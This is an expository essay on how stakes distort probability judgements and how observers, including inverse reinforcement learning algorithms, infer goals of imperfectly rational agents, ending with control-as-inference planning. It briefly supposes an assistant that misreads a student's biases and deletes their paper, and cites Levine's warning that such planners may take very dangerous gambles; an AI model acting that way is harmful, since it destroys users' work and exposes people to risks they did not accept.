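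Zeckhauser and Sunstein found a similar pattern when they asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the disease was described plainly, students would pay an average of $59 to remove a one-in-a-million risk and $241 to remove a risk ten times as large. When the description was gruesome, the averages were $211 and $250. But each group had only 13 to 20 students. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) also found that people demanded the same payment to accept a 1 percent chance of a shock as to accept a certain shock.

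The result with the kiss did not replicate when Klein and colleagues repeated the study with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2* (2018). In the replication, 51 percent of people chose the kiss when it was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. Another study casts doubt on the result with shocks. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), Gregory Berns and colleagues offered people lotteries over real shocks and found decision weights similar to those in earlier studies of money.

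*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) provides better evidence that people choose differently when outcomes are unpleasant. Forty students said how much they would pay to avoid drug side effects such as memory loss and insomnia. They then chose between drugs with different chances of these effects, and between lotteries that replaced each side effect with the amount the student would pay to avoid it. On average, students' choices differed between the drug and money versions of 46 percent of the pairs. They chose the option with the higher expected value 61 percent of the time with money and 49 percent with side effects. Many seem to have compared how bad the side effects were and ignored how likely they were. In a later study, Pachur and colleagues recorded what people looked at and found that they attended less to the probabilities when the outcomes were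 side effects.

Emotion may not be the cause, though. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov point out in *Valuing Money and Things* (2010) that an amount of money is already a number, so it is easier to multiply by a probability than most other outcomes are. Insomnia is both upsetting and hard to multiply by a probability, so either emotion or the difficulty of multiplying could explain the drug choices.

### When an underestimate costs more

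The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in 1994 that when overestimating and underestimating a risk have unequal consequences, people shift their estimates to avoid the worse mistake. With a cold, neither mistake matters much. But someone who underestimates the risk of meningitis may see a doctor too late, while someone who overestimates it loses an afternoon.

To see what the best report would be, suppose each percentage point of underestimation costs a, and each point of overestimation costs b. Let F(r) be the probability, in the reporter's opinion, that the true figure lies below r. Raising the report slightly above r saves a if the truth is higher and costs b if it is lower. The report should go up until the two balance:

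a × [1 − F(r)] = b × F(r), so F(r) = a / (a + b)

A participant who glances at the orchard might think that the share of yellow trees is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. If the apples are sour and an underestimate is just as bad as an overestimate, the best report is the middle of the range, 5 percent. If the apples are poisonous and an underestimate is nine times as bad as an overestimate, F(r) should be 0.9 and the best report is 9 percent.

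Whether the bad apples are poisonous or sour, the participant believes that a randomly chosen apple has a 5 percent chance of being bad, which is the average over the range. The participant has reason to report a higher number for poison only if they are uncertain about the figure. Someone who had counted the trees would report the same number in both cases. There is also no reason to raise the estimate if nobody can act on it, because neither overestimating nor underestimating would do any harm. Harris and colleagues favour this explanation because it accounts for the effect of control.

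But an inflated report helps only if the losses depend on the report itself, for example because the farmer would blame an adviser for false reassurance. It does not help a farmer who weighs risks correctly. Suppose building a fence would lower his utility by 8 units and prevent a poisoning that would lower it by 100. If the probability of poisoning is 5 percent, the expected loss is 5 units and the fence is not worth building. If the adviser tells him 9 percent, he builds it and gives up 8 units to avoid an expected loss of 5. The severity of the poisoning has then counted twice, once in his utilities and once in the adviser's figure.

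It is hard to tell whether participants in the orchard experiments came to believe the higher figures or only reported them. Harris thinks their beliefs probably changed, and bases this partly on a bargaining study by William Bottom and Paul Paese. In that study, buyers and sellers of a used truck privately estimated the worst price the other side would accept. Their estimates were too optimistic, even though the other side never saw them. Some kept to their estimates after hearing the real figure and decided that their opponents were lying. But these bargainers had money at stake, so wishful thinking could have produced the same result. Paying participants in the orchard experiments for accurate estimates would be a more direct test, because the payment should bring the estimates down if only the reports are inflated.

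### Drawing the important outcomes first

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu offer an explanation based on sampling in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. Like the Bayesian sampler, their agent imagines a few cases and judges from those. Drawing cases in proportion to their probability works badly when a rare outcome matters a great deal. In their example, Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, an agent sampling this way needs 51 draws to be 99.99 percent sure of imagining the fatal outcome.

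The agent can instead draw outcomes with other probabilities, q, and correct for this afterwards by giving each draw a weight of p/q, where p is the true probability. With N draws, the variance of its estimate of expected utility is approximately

(1/N) × Σ p(o)² × [u(o) − ū]² / q(o)

where u(o) is the utility of outcome o and ū is the average utility. To make this as small as possible while the q's sum to 1, the agent must make p(o)² × [u(o) − ū]² / q(o)² the same for every outcome. Therefore

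q(o) is proportional to p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

Lieder and colleagues describe utility-weighted sampling, in which an agent imagines an outcome more often if it is likely, and also if it is much better or much worse than average.

#### A 1 percent chance of losing 1,000

An agent might have a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 units of utility and a 99 percent chance of losing nothing, for an average of −10. The loss is 990 units from the average, and multiplying that distance by the loss's probability gives 0.01 × 990 = 9.9. The harmless outcome is 10 units away, which gives 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. Because the two products are equal, the agent draws the loss half the time, although it has a 1 percent chance of happening.

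The weights correct for this. A draw of the loss gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a draw of the harmless outcome gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. An agent that has drawn one of each estimates its expected utility as

[0.02 × (−1,000) + 1.98 × 0] / (0.02 + 1.98) = −10

which is exactly right.

Suppose someone offers this agent insurance. It should buy a policy that costs 5 and refuse one that costs 15. With ten utility-weighted draws, it decides correctly 83 percent of the time for each policy. About 90 percent of the time, an agent that takes ten ordinary draws never draws the loss, so it refuses even the cheaper policy.

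An agent that judged frequency only by counting its draws would say that the loss happens half the time. In Lieder and colleagues' model, the agent applies the same weights to frequencies, which removes most of the error. With two draws, it gets one loss and one non-loss half the time and gives the correct answer, 1 percent. A quarter of the time it draws no losses and answers 0, and a quarter of the time it draws only losses and answers 100 percent, so its average answer is 25.5 percent. The average falls to 7.4 percent with four draws and 1.4 percent with ten.

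Estimates of a 1 percent probability are too high on average because they can be at most one percentage point too low but up to 99 points too high. Estimates of expected utility are also skewed upward in size, but this affects decisions less. An agent that mistakenly expects to lose 1,000 will buy insurance for 5, just as it would if it correctly expected to lose 10.

#### Problems with very few draws

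The lopsided errors are still a problem for the theory. Lieder and colleagues aim to minimise the average squared error of the estimate, which has one part due to variance and another due to bias. They ignore the bias because it shrinks faster as the number of draws grows, but the theory is about agents that can take only a few draws. In the insurance example with two draws, utility-weighted sampling has an average squared error of about 245,000, compared with 4,950 for ordinary sampling, and it becomes more accurate only from the eleventh draw. An agent with two draws would also pay 400 for the insurance a quarter of the time.

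The agent also needs the average utility before it can start, but that average is what it is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest that it could use the average of similar past decisions, or zero if it knows nothing. If it used zero in the insurance example, every draw would be of the loss.

Their method for choosing between two acts works better. The agent draws each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by the difference the choice would make. The policy that costs 5 saves 995 if the loss occurs and wastes 5 if it does not. Since 0.01 × 995 = 9.95 and 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, the loss makes up about 67 percent of the draws. After weighting, each draw counts as one vote for whichever act does better in that case, so most votes favor buying. The loss makes up 40 percent of the draws at a price of 15 and only 1.5 percent at a price of 400, so at both prices most votes favor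 refusing. A majority vote therefore tends to be correct, and no single draw can outweigh the rest.

This method also fits the orchard experiments better. If the agent only estimates an average, an orchard with two kinds of apple gives half good and half bad draws, whether the bad apples are sour or deadly. If the agent is choosing whether to build a fence, deadlier apples make the choice matter more, so they take up more of the draws. If nothing can be done, the agent has no choice to inform and no reason to draw deadly apples more often.

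#### Evidence for utility-weighted sampling

Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015 and how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. Across 37 events, participants tended to overestimate an event's frequency more when the event was more extreme, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Participants put the number of murders about 160 times too high and the number of suicides about ten times too high. They overestimated divorces by 27 percent and underestimated house moves by about half.

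The more extreme events were also rarer, so a general tendency to overestimate rare events could explain much of this. Lieder and colleagues therefore turned to experiments by Christopher Madan and colleagues, in which people repeatedly chose between doors that gave or took away points. One risky door gave 40 points or nothing, equally often, and another took 40 points or nothing. Afterwards, people overestimated how often the extreme outcomes had occurred, and those outcomes tended to come to mind first. Rarity cannot explain this result. With four draws, the model predicts the direction of these errors but tends to make them too large. Lieder and colleagues think this may be because the model leaves out forgetting.

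In 60 problems with stated odds, the model also predicted people's choices better than the standard form of prospect theory, the best-known account of how people depart from expected utility. It did worse than a version of prospect theory with random error added.

Utility-weighted sampling should exaggerate good extremes as well as bad ones, as it did with the door that gave 40 points. Harris tested desirable outcomes in four experiments and found no such effect. But his participants could see all the evidence, while Madan's had to rely on memory. The sampling theory seems most convincing for remembered events, and the asymmetric loss explanation for advice that someone else will use.

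### Distortions that help a noisy decision-maker

A distortion can help a limited mind without depending on utility. *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision* (Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that reads the prizes and probabilities of two gambles correctly but makes random errors when it compares them. The agent's internal numbers must stay between 0 and 1.

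Suppose the gambles have expected values of 0.04 and 0.09. With noise set at 0.1 in Juechems and colleagues' formula, the agent picks the better gamble 62 percent of the time. If it first replaces every prize and probability with its square root, the values become 0.2 and 0.3. This doubles the gap, and the agent picks the better gamble 73 percent of the time. The same change narrows the gap between two gambles with high expected values, but most gambles have low expected values when prizes and probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

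Taking the square root raises every probability between 0 and 1, whereas people's choices usually imply that they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Juechems and colleagues obtain this pattern by assuming that people also dislike unpredictable outcomes. They tested this with 200 people, who each made 250 choices between gambles. One group played the gambles they chose, while the other received the expected value for certain, which removed the unpredictability. As predicted, the usual pattern better fitted the first group's choices, and a curve like the square root better fitted the second group's.

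This distortion depends only on an outcome's probability. It could help explain why people give too much weight to rare events, but it cannot explain why they rate poison as more likely than sourness when both have the same probability.

### Whether stakes belong in a judgement

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists must consider the stakes when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

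Under expected utility theory, one should accept a hypothesis when its probability is above A / (A + R), where A is the loss from wrongly accepting it and R is the loss from wrongly rejecting it. The threshold is 80 percent if selling defective buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, and 99.9 percent if releasing a lethal drug is 999 times as bad as withholding a safe one.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to others. A batch of polio vaccine might be for children or for animals, so no single threshold for accepting that it is safe could be right for both. In the orchard example, an adviser who followed Jeffrey would report a probability of 5 percent, and the farmer, who knows what a fence costs, would decide whether to build one.

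Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that settling on a probability of 5 percent means accepting the hypothesis that the evidence supports 5 percent, so the question of whether the evidence is strong enough arises again. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. The agent at the frozen lake, for example, moved from 0.5 to 0.8 by Bayes' rule without having to declare anything proved.

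That answer works well for an exact Bayesian, but anyone who can only approximate Bayes' rule has to decide when to stop refining an estimate. A person looking at the orchard could count another row of trees, and counting more rows makes sense if the apples are poisonous. As with sampling, higher stakes justify a more precise estimate but not a higher one.

The stakes may sometimes also properly affect whether a report errs high or low. Participants in the orchard experiments answered on a scale with steps of five percentage points, starting at 0 percent, which was labelled "Absolutely Impossible". Someone who thought that 2 percent of the trees were yellow had to choose between 0 and 5. The closer answer is 0, and it does no harm if the apples are only sour. If they are poisonous, it is reasonable to choose 5 rather than tell a father that his daughter cannot be poisoned. A finer scale would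 let the person answer 2 percent in both cases. Rudner could object that the person must still choose between 2.1 and 2.2, but much less would depend on that choice.

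## Inferring the goals of an agent that reasons badly

In the decoy effect, adding an inferior option changes the choice between two others. Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* introduces the effect with a diner who is choosing between Xi'an noodles and eggplant, and leans slightly towards the eggplant. The diner then notices a third dish, Lanzhou noodles, which are similar to the Xi'an noodles but less tasty, and orders the Xi'an noodles. This is a problem for anyone who infers goals from choices, because the diner seems to prefer the eggplant to the Xi'an noodles before noticing the third dish, and the Xi'an noodles to the eggplant afterwards.

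An agent that gives every dish a fixed utility and picks the highest could not behave like this, because adding a dish it never orders would not change its choice. People may have behaved this way in earlier experiments because the options were about equally valuable, so it hardly mattered which one they chose. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* by varying the difference in expected value between the options. The decoy effect persisted when the choice had consequences, but disappeared when the difference was large.

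### Fixed preferences seen through noise

Howes, Warren and colleagues argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016) that an agent doing its best to maximise expected value would also show the effect if it could calculate values only roughly. Such an agent can learn more about the options' values by comparing them, and a decoy gives it more comparisons.

In a simplified version, any dish is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to the diner, who has only a first impression of which of two dishes is better. The impression is right 60 percent of the time. With two dishes on the menu, the diner should follow it and order the eggplant. The third dish adds a comparison the diner is sure about, which is that the Xi'an noodles beat the Lanzhou noodles. A dish that beats another one picked at random is probably a good dish, so its expected value rises from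 5 to 6.7, and the odds that it also beats the eggplant rise from 1:1 to 2:1. The first impression favours the eggplant by 3 to 2. Combining the two gives

odds that the Xi'an noodles are better = 2 × 2/3 = 4/3

At this probability of 0.57, the Xi'an noodles now have an expected value about one point higher than the eggplant, so the diner should switch. If the first impression were right more than 75 percent of the time, the diner should stay with the eggplant. This fits the finding that large differences in value remove the effect.

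On this account, the diner's preferences never changed, and the diner may have liked the Xi'an noodles more all along and only found out with the decoy's help. Aronowitz calls this the structural model. She contrasts it with a dispositional model based on Thomas Icard's proposal that a subjective probability is a tendency to produce certain samples. Icard compares the mind to a Galton box, in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell curve, although nothing in the box represents a bell curve. On the dispositional model, the diner's preference is likewise a tendency to come up with "eggplant" when given one menu and "Xi'an noodles" when given another, with no hidden ranking of dishes behind it.

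### Where are the preferences?

Aronowitz adjusts the two models so that they share all their mathematics and, given the same menu, produce the same orders with the same frequencies. The models still differ in how they describe the diner's rationality. In the structural model, the diner has consistent preferences and makes the best use of the information that gets through the noise, but sometimes orders a dish they like less. In the dispositional model, the diner's orders always express their preferences, but the preferences vary with the menu. Aronowitz calls the difficulty of choosing between such models the individuation problem. The choice has practical consequences. A waiter who accepted the structural model could do the diner a favour by recommending the Xi'an noodles whatever else was on the menu, but on the dispositional model the diner has no preference independent of the menu for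 the waiter to satisfy.

She considers three ways to settle the matter. Ideal decision theory does not help, because it describes which choices an agent should make, not how the agent produces them. Its standard arguments, such as that incoherent probabilities expose an agent to bets it is certain to lose, concern behaviour. We might choose whichever model is closer to the ideal, but we would then have to decide whether consistent preferences matter more than choices that match preferences. We would also be assuming that people are fairly rational, which is part of what we are using the models to find out.

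Data can help a little. If neuroscientists found an orderly ranking of dishes in the brain, the dispositional model would look needlessly complicated. But the structural model does not require the ranking to take any particular form, so failing to find an orderly ranking would not refute that model.

*Learning What to Want* proposes a behavioural test to distinguish stable preferences that an agent gradually uncovers from values that depend on context. It predicts that a diner who sees the original two-dish menu again will go back to the eggplant, whereas a diner who had discovered a lasting preference would not. Experiments in which decoys work repeatedly favour the first prediction. They are evidence against the explanation that the diner learns from the decoy and remembers the lesson, but a diner with fixed preferences who forgets the lesson would also go back to the eggplant. Aronowitz's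 two models would make the same prediction here, as they do everywhere else.

We can use simplicity to judge whether someone has a fixed ranking of options only in extreme cases. If their choices were almost perfectly consistent, a fixed ranking would be the simplest explanation. If their choices were nearly random, a hidden ranking would explain very little. People seem to be somewhere in between. Aronowitz concludes that we need new principles about how limited agents should reason, covering matters like efficiency and learning, and that neither decision theory nor psychology supplies them alone.

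### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Machine learning researchers face this problem when they try to teach a system what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes an agent's behaviour and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation and serves as the agent's utility. Most of these algorithms assume that the agent chooses the best available action, apart from random noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an algorithm could infer without knowing how rational the agent is.

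One way to model an agent is to divide it into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The policy determines what the agent does in every situation, and the planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. Even a coherent agent's preferences can fit several pairs of probabilities and utilities, but the observer at least knows that such an agent maximises expected utility. Without that knowledge, every reward function fits every policy, because some planner would turn one into the other.

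Suppose an agent at the frozen lake can either cross or stay ashore, and it crosses exactly when it sees footprints. The table gives three reward functions that fit this policy.

| Situation and action | Rational agent, takes the highest reward | Anti-rational agent, takes the lowest reward | Agent with a fixed rule, ignores rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footprints, cross | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Footprints, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
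| No footprints, cross | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No footprints, stay | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The wishful thinker with a β of 0.01 also fits. As before, it crosses after seeing footprints. Without footprints, it believes the ice will hold with probability 0.46, though the evidence supports 0.32, and it stays.

Watching the agent at more lakes would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. The choice of explanation matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose a helper can lay a plank across the ice or block the way. If the plank is worth 1 and the barrier −1 to the rational agent, they are worth −1 and 1 to the anti-rational agent. A wrong guess then yields 2 less than a right one, and tossing a coin yields 1 less on average, whichever agent it is. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that, whatever the helper does, it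 loses at least half as much as in the worst case under some possible reward function.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million characters long. An explanation of that policy can't be much shorter than that, because applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy. The fixed-rule explanation is the policy's program plus a statement that all rewards are zero. The rational explanation adds a short instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does, and another to choose the highest reward. The anti-rational explanation instead gives those actions a reward of -1 and chooses the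 lowest reward. All three are close to the shortest possible length.

The true explanation of a person's behavior also has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann think that this takes a great deal of extra information. In one experiment, for example, having people think about the last digits of their social security number changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify how much of each price came from the bias. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

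This part of the case is a conjecture. Perhaps human behaviour comes from a few goals and a few simple biases, and the true explanation could then be the shortest program for the policy. Rival explanations could include that program and be only slightly longer. Even a small difference can matter, because a simplicity prior typically halves the probability for each extra bit, so ten bits make odds of about 1,000 to 1. But a difference that small may depend on the programming language, such as whether it has a built-in command for finding the largest number but not the smallest. Changing both signs in the *true* explanation also adds very little length, so simplicity gives no good reason to prefer a person's real goals to their exact opposites.

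Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker and must call Bob's bet or fold. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. She calls in both cases, with opposite beliefs and opposite desires. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. Even then, we would have to know that a variable named "probability of winning" represented that probability, and a human brain has no named variables.

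### Assuming a particular bias

The most direct response is to build the expected mistakes into the algorithm's model of the agent. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which makes nearby rewards seem especially attractive. An agent with this bias might divide the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + d.

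One of their agents, Alice, sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way. She discounts a reward by dividing its value by one plus the number of steps to it. Suppose the donut is worth 6 to her, and she starts three steps from the donut shop and five from the café. The donut then seems worth 6/4 = 1.5, so she heads for the café only if its value is above 9. One step from the donut shop, the donut seems worth 6/2 = 3 and the café is three steps away, so she gives in only if the café is worth less than 12. An observer who knows that she discounts this way and does not foresee the temptation can infer from her detour that the café is worth between 9 and 12. An agent without the bias would have walked to the café, and the observer could infer only that it was worth more than 6. *Human irrationality* (2021) makes the more general point that knowing how an agent is irrational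 can make its goals easier to infer than if it were perfectly rational.

When an agent chose the donut shop twice and the café once, Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café. The agent had taken a longer route to the café, which the model treated as a way of avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54 percent also thought the agent preferred the café, though in so small a sample that is not clearly different from an even split. An algorithm that allowed only for random noise inferred a preference for donuts.

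But the walk can have other explanations. In another experiment, people who did not know what the agent believed suggested that it had been heading for a noodle shop, unaware that the shop was closed. Assuming the wrong bias can also mislead an algorithm badly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, works late into the night and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated how long the work would take. An algorithm that expected hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so the student could write it again.

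### Learning the biases

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead, using a neural network to model it. They simulated 12 agents moving around small grids, some optimal, some short-sighted, some overconfident, and half of them with added noise. They assumed that each agent planned in the same way on every grid, but this is not enough to distinguish an agent that maximises R from one that minimises −R. They therefore added a further assumption, either by giving the algorithm the agent's rewards on some of the grids or by starting with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent and adjusting it from there.

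They scored each method by the reward that an optimal planner would earn if it pursued the inferred goal.

| What the algorithm assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67% |
| The agent is optimal apart from noise | 80% |
| Biases learned, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Biases learned, starting from a nearly optimal agent | 86% |
| Biases learned, with neither assumption | 3% |

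The last method was also the best at predicting what the agents would do. On new grids, it predicted 72 percent of the optimal agent's moves, while the other methods in the table predicted between 60 and 64 percent. Its explanation fitted the behaviour very well but was useless for inferring what the agent wanted, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network was an imperfect planner. When the agent was optimal, inference with an exact model of planning recovered 98 percent of the possible reward, compared with 87 percent for the learned planner with known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a practical method would need to combine learning with some knowledge of human biases.

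Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like near-optimality normative, because they are judgments about which goals, and which ways of pursuing them, are reasonable, and behaviour alone cannot justify them. People must already share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

### How much does a wrong model matter?

No model of human reasoning will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model leads to only a small mistake about the goal. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a robot that is wrong about which options a person had. In the worst case, the person's choice is the least helpful for their true goal among the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot infers the opposite goal.

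*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small change to the agent's behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the construction changes the behaviour at exactly the actions the algorithm observes, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The paper also proves that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, this condition means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again.

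In Hong and colleagues' experiments, better models did lead to better inferences. In one, ten people played a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and they tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. As the model became more like the human players, its estimate of the pad's location improved.

Skalse and Abate began a more general analysis in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but their later results are much less encouraging. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that the usual methods can go badly wrong if they use a slightly incorrect discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay.

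For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 when it leaves one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the two cancel, because 0.90 × 1,000 = 900. With a discount factor of 0.91, the visit has a net value of −10, so the agent avoids the room. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.90 will conclude that the agent dislikes something else about the room. If the reward and penalty are both 1,000 times larger, the net loss grows from 10 to 10,000, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can dominate everything else the observer infers. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about how actions affect the world. By contrast, the observer can be completely wrong about the amount of noise in the standard models and still rank all policies correctly.

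These guarantees have to cover every possible reward function, including strange ones with huge rewards that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions might help, as long as the true one remains. Hong and colleagues' experiments had done this to an extreme degree. Their algorithm was given the kind of goal the agent had and needed to estimate only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it could not have inferred the opposite goal. Their results are good evidence that a better model of human mistakes helps to fill in the details of a goal, but little evidence about how to discover an unknown goal.

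### Calling an imperfect agent goal-directed

In *Goal-directedness*, Rogers considers a wasp caught in a trap baited with sugar water. If we judge the wasp only by results, the best explanation is that it wanted to be in the trap. A weak chess player who usually loses would likewise seem to be trying to lose. Rogers wants a definition of goal-directedness that depends less on competence.

His solution is to build an explanation in layers. It starts with the observer's own model of the world, changes this into the agent's model, and then adds a goal, limits on what the agent knows and limits on how well it reasons. Each departure from perfect rationality makes the explanation more complex, so it is justified only if it improves the predictions. A single false belief is enough to explain the wasp's behaviour, which makes sense if it wants to bring food to its nest and overestimates its chance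 of getting out of the trap.

Limited knowledge can have the same effect. Suppose an animal cannot tell sweet berries, worth +2, from poisonous ones, worth −100. It should avoid both kinds if more than about one berry in fifty is poisonous. An observer who can tell them apart might think the animal dislikes sweet berries.

But Rogers conjectures that a sufficiently complicated set of false beliefs could explain any behaviour, even with a simple goal and perfect reasoning, and that a sufficiently complicated goal or set of limitations could too. He expects the line between goal-directed and other behaviour to be blurry. An explanation that lists everything the wasp does and calls each action its goal is as complicated as the behaviour itself. The explanation that the wasp wants sugar and has one false belief is short, and it also predicts behaviour in new cases. For instance, the wasp should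 ignore a trap baited with plain water, whereas a wasp that wanted to be trapped should fly in.

A goal can predict an agent's behaviour well even when other goals also fit. We can therefore be fairly confident that an agent is goal-directed but still need a further assumption to identify its goal.

The chess player shows what such an assumption might look like. Suppose we assume that thinking longer generally helps an agent get what it wants. Then, if the player wins more often when given more time to think, we can infer that it was probably trying to win. Without the assumption, we can't rule out an anti-rational player that wants to lose but always chooses the move it thinks worst for that purpose, because it would also win more often with more time. Aronowitz tentatively makes a similar assumption about sampling, suggesting that something has gone wrong if an unlimited number of samples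 does not lead to better choices.

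## Planning by assuming success in reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its actions. An agent that already has a goal can do the reverse by supposing that it will succeed and inferring what it must have done. Researchers call this control as inference, and it lets them make plans using general-purpose algorithms for probabilistic inference. But supposing success also changes what the agent believes about the world, so a correct use of Bayes' rule produces wishful thinking.

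### Success as evidence

In reinforcement learning, each action brings the agent a reward and may move it to a new state. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no "optimality" variable to each step of the agent's model. The probability of a "yes" is exp(r), where r is the reward, so the reward is a log probability. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, rewards must not be positive. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures this and changes nothing else.

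The agent then assumes that every optimality variable is "yes", which we can call success, and asks which actions it probably took. Let Q(s, a) be the logarithm of the probability of success from now on if the agent takes action a in state s, and let V(s) be the same quantity before it has chosen an action. To succeed from now on, the agent must succeed at this step and then from whatever state s′ comes next:

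exp Q(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′)

Taking logarithms gives the rule for working backwards from the last step, known as the backup:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], the reward plus the average value of the next state. The two rules agree if each action can lead to only one state. If an action can lead to states with different values, log E[exp V(s′)] is higher than the average, because the exponential gives the best outcomes extra weight.

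The assumption of success also changes the agent's model of what its actions do. By Bayes' rule,

p(s′ | s, a, success) = p(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′) / E[exp V(s′)]

which is exponential tilting with a β of 1.

### A gamble worth 0.6

Suppose a safe action pays 1, while a risky one pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The risky action pays 0.6 on average, but exact inference values it at

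ln(0.2 × e³ + 0.8 × e⁰) = ln(4.02 + 0.80) ≈ 1.57

and gives winning a probability of 4.02 / 4.82, or about 0.83. If the agent had no prior leaning towards either action, it now takes each in proportion to exp Q, so it gambles 64 percent of the time. It earns 0.74 on average. Tossing a coin to choose between the actions would earn 0.80.

The arithmetic is correct. After subtracting 3 from every reward, a win always counts as a success and a loss counts as one with probability e⁻³, or about 0.05. The probability of a win, given a success, is therefore 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83. If a reliable witness had watched the gamble and reported a success, 0.83 would be the right probability. But the gamble has not taken place, so there is nothing to report. The footprints at the frozen lake were real evidence, whereas this agent treats a success it only hopes for as if it had been observed.

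The error can be very large. A lottery that pays 20 with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise costs 5, has an expected value of almost exactly −5. Exact inference assigns it a value of about +6.2 and assigns the jackpot a probability close to 1. Levine warns that an agent that plans this way may take extremely dangerous actions as long as they have some chance of a high reward.

Changing the stakes confirms that utility causes the error. If the prize in the first gamble rises from 3 to 4, the probability the agent assigns to winning rises from 0.83 to 0.93. An engineer can read the 0.83 in the program. The agent's choices alone would not prove the error, since they also fit correct beliefs and a distorted utility.

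### Keeping the dice fair

Levine describes the mistake as letting the agent suppose that it controls the world as well as its own actions, at a price that rises the further the supposed world departs from the real one. This is the same bargain that Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker makes. His repair is to forbid it. The probabilities of the next state stay as they are, and the agent infers only its policy. The policy then maximises

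average total reward + average entropy of the policy

where entropy measures how random the choices are. The backup goes back to r + E[V], the risky action is worth 0.6 again, and the probability of winning is 0.2.

Levine finds the repair "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" because the agent has to search for the best approximation to the answer among those that leave the environment's dynamics unchanged, rather than just write down a model and compute the answer. An engineer therefore has to specify which variables the inference algorithm may change. The entropy term also makes the agent partly random, so it still gambles 40 percent of the time and earns 0.84 on average.

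Multiplying all the rewards by a large number removes most of this randomness. With rewards ten times as large, the repaired agent takes the safe action 98 percent of the time. The same change makes an agent that uses exact inference perform worse. It values the gamble at 2.84 in the original units, close to the full prize, and almost always takes it.

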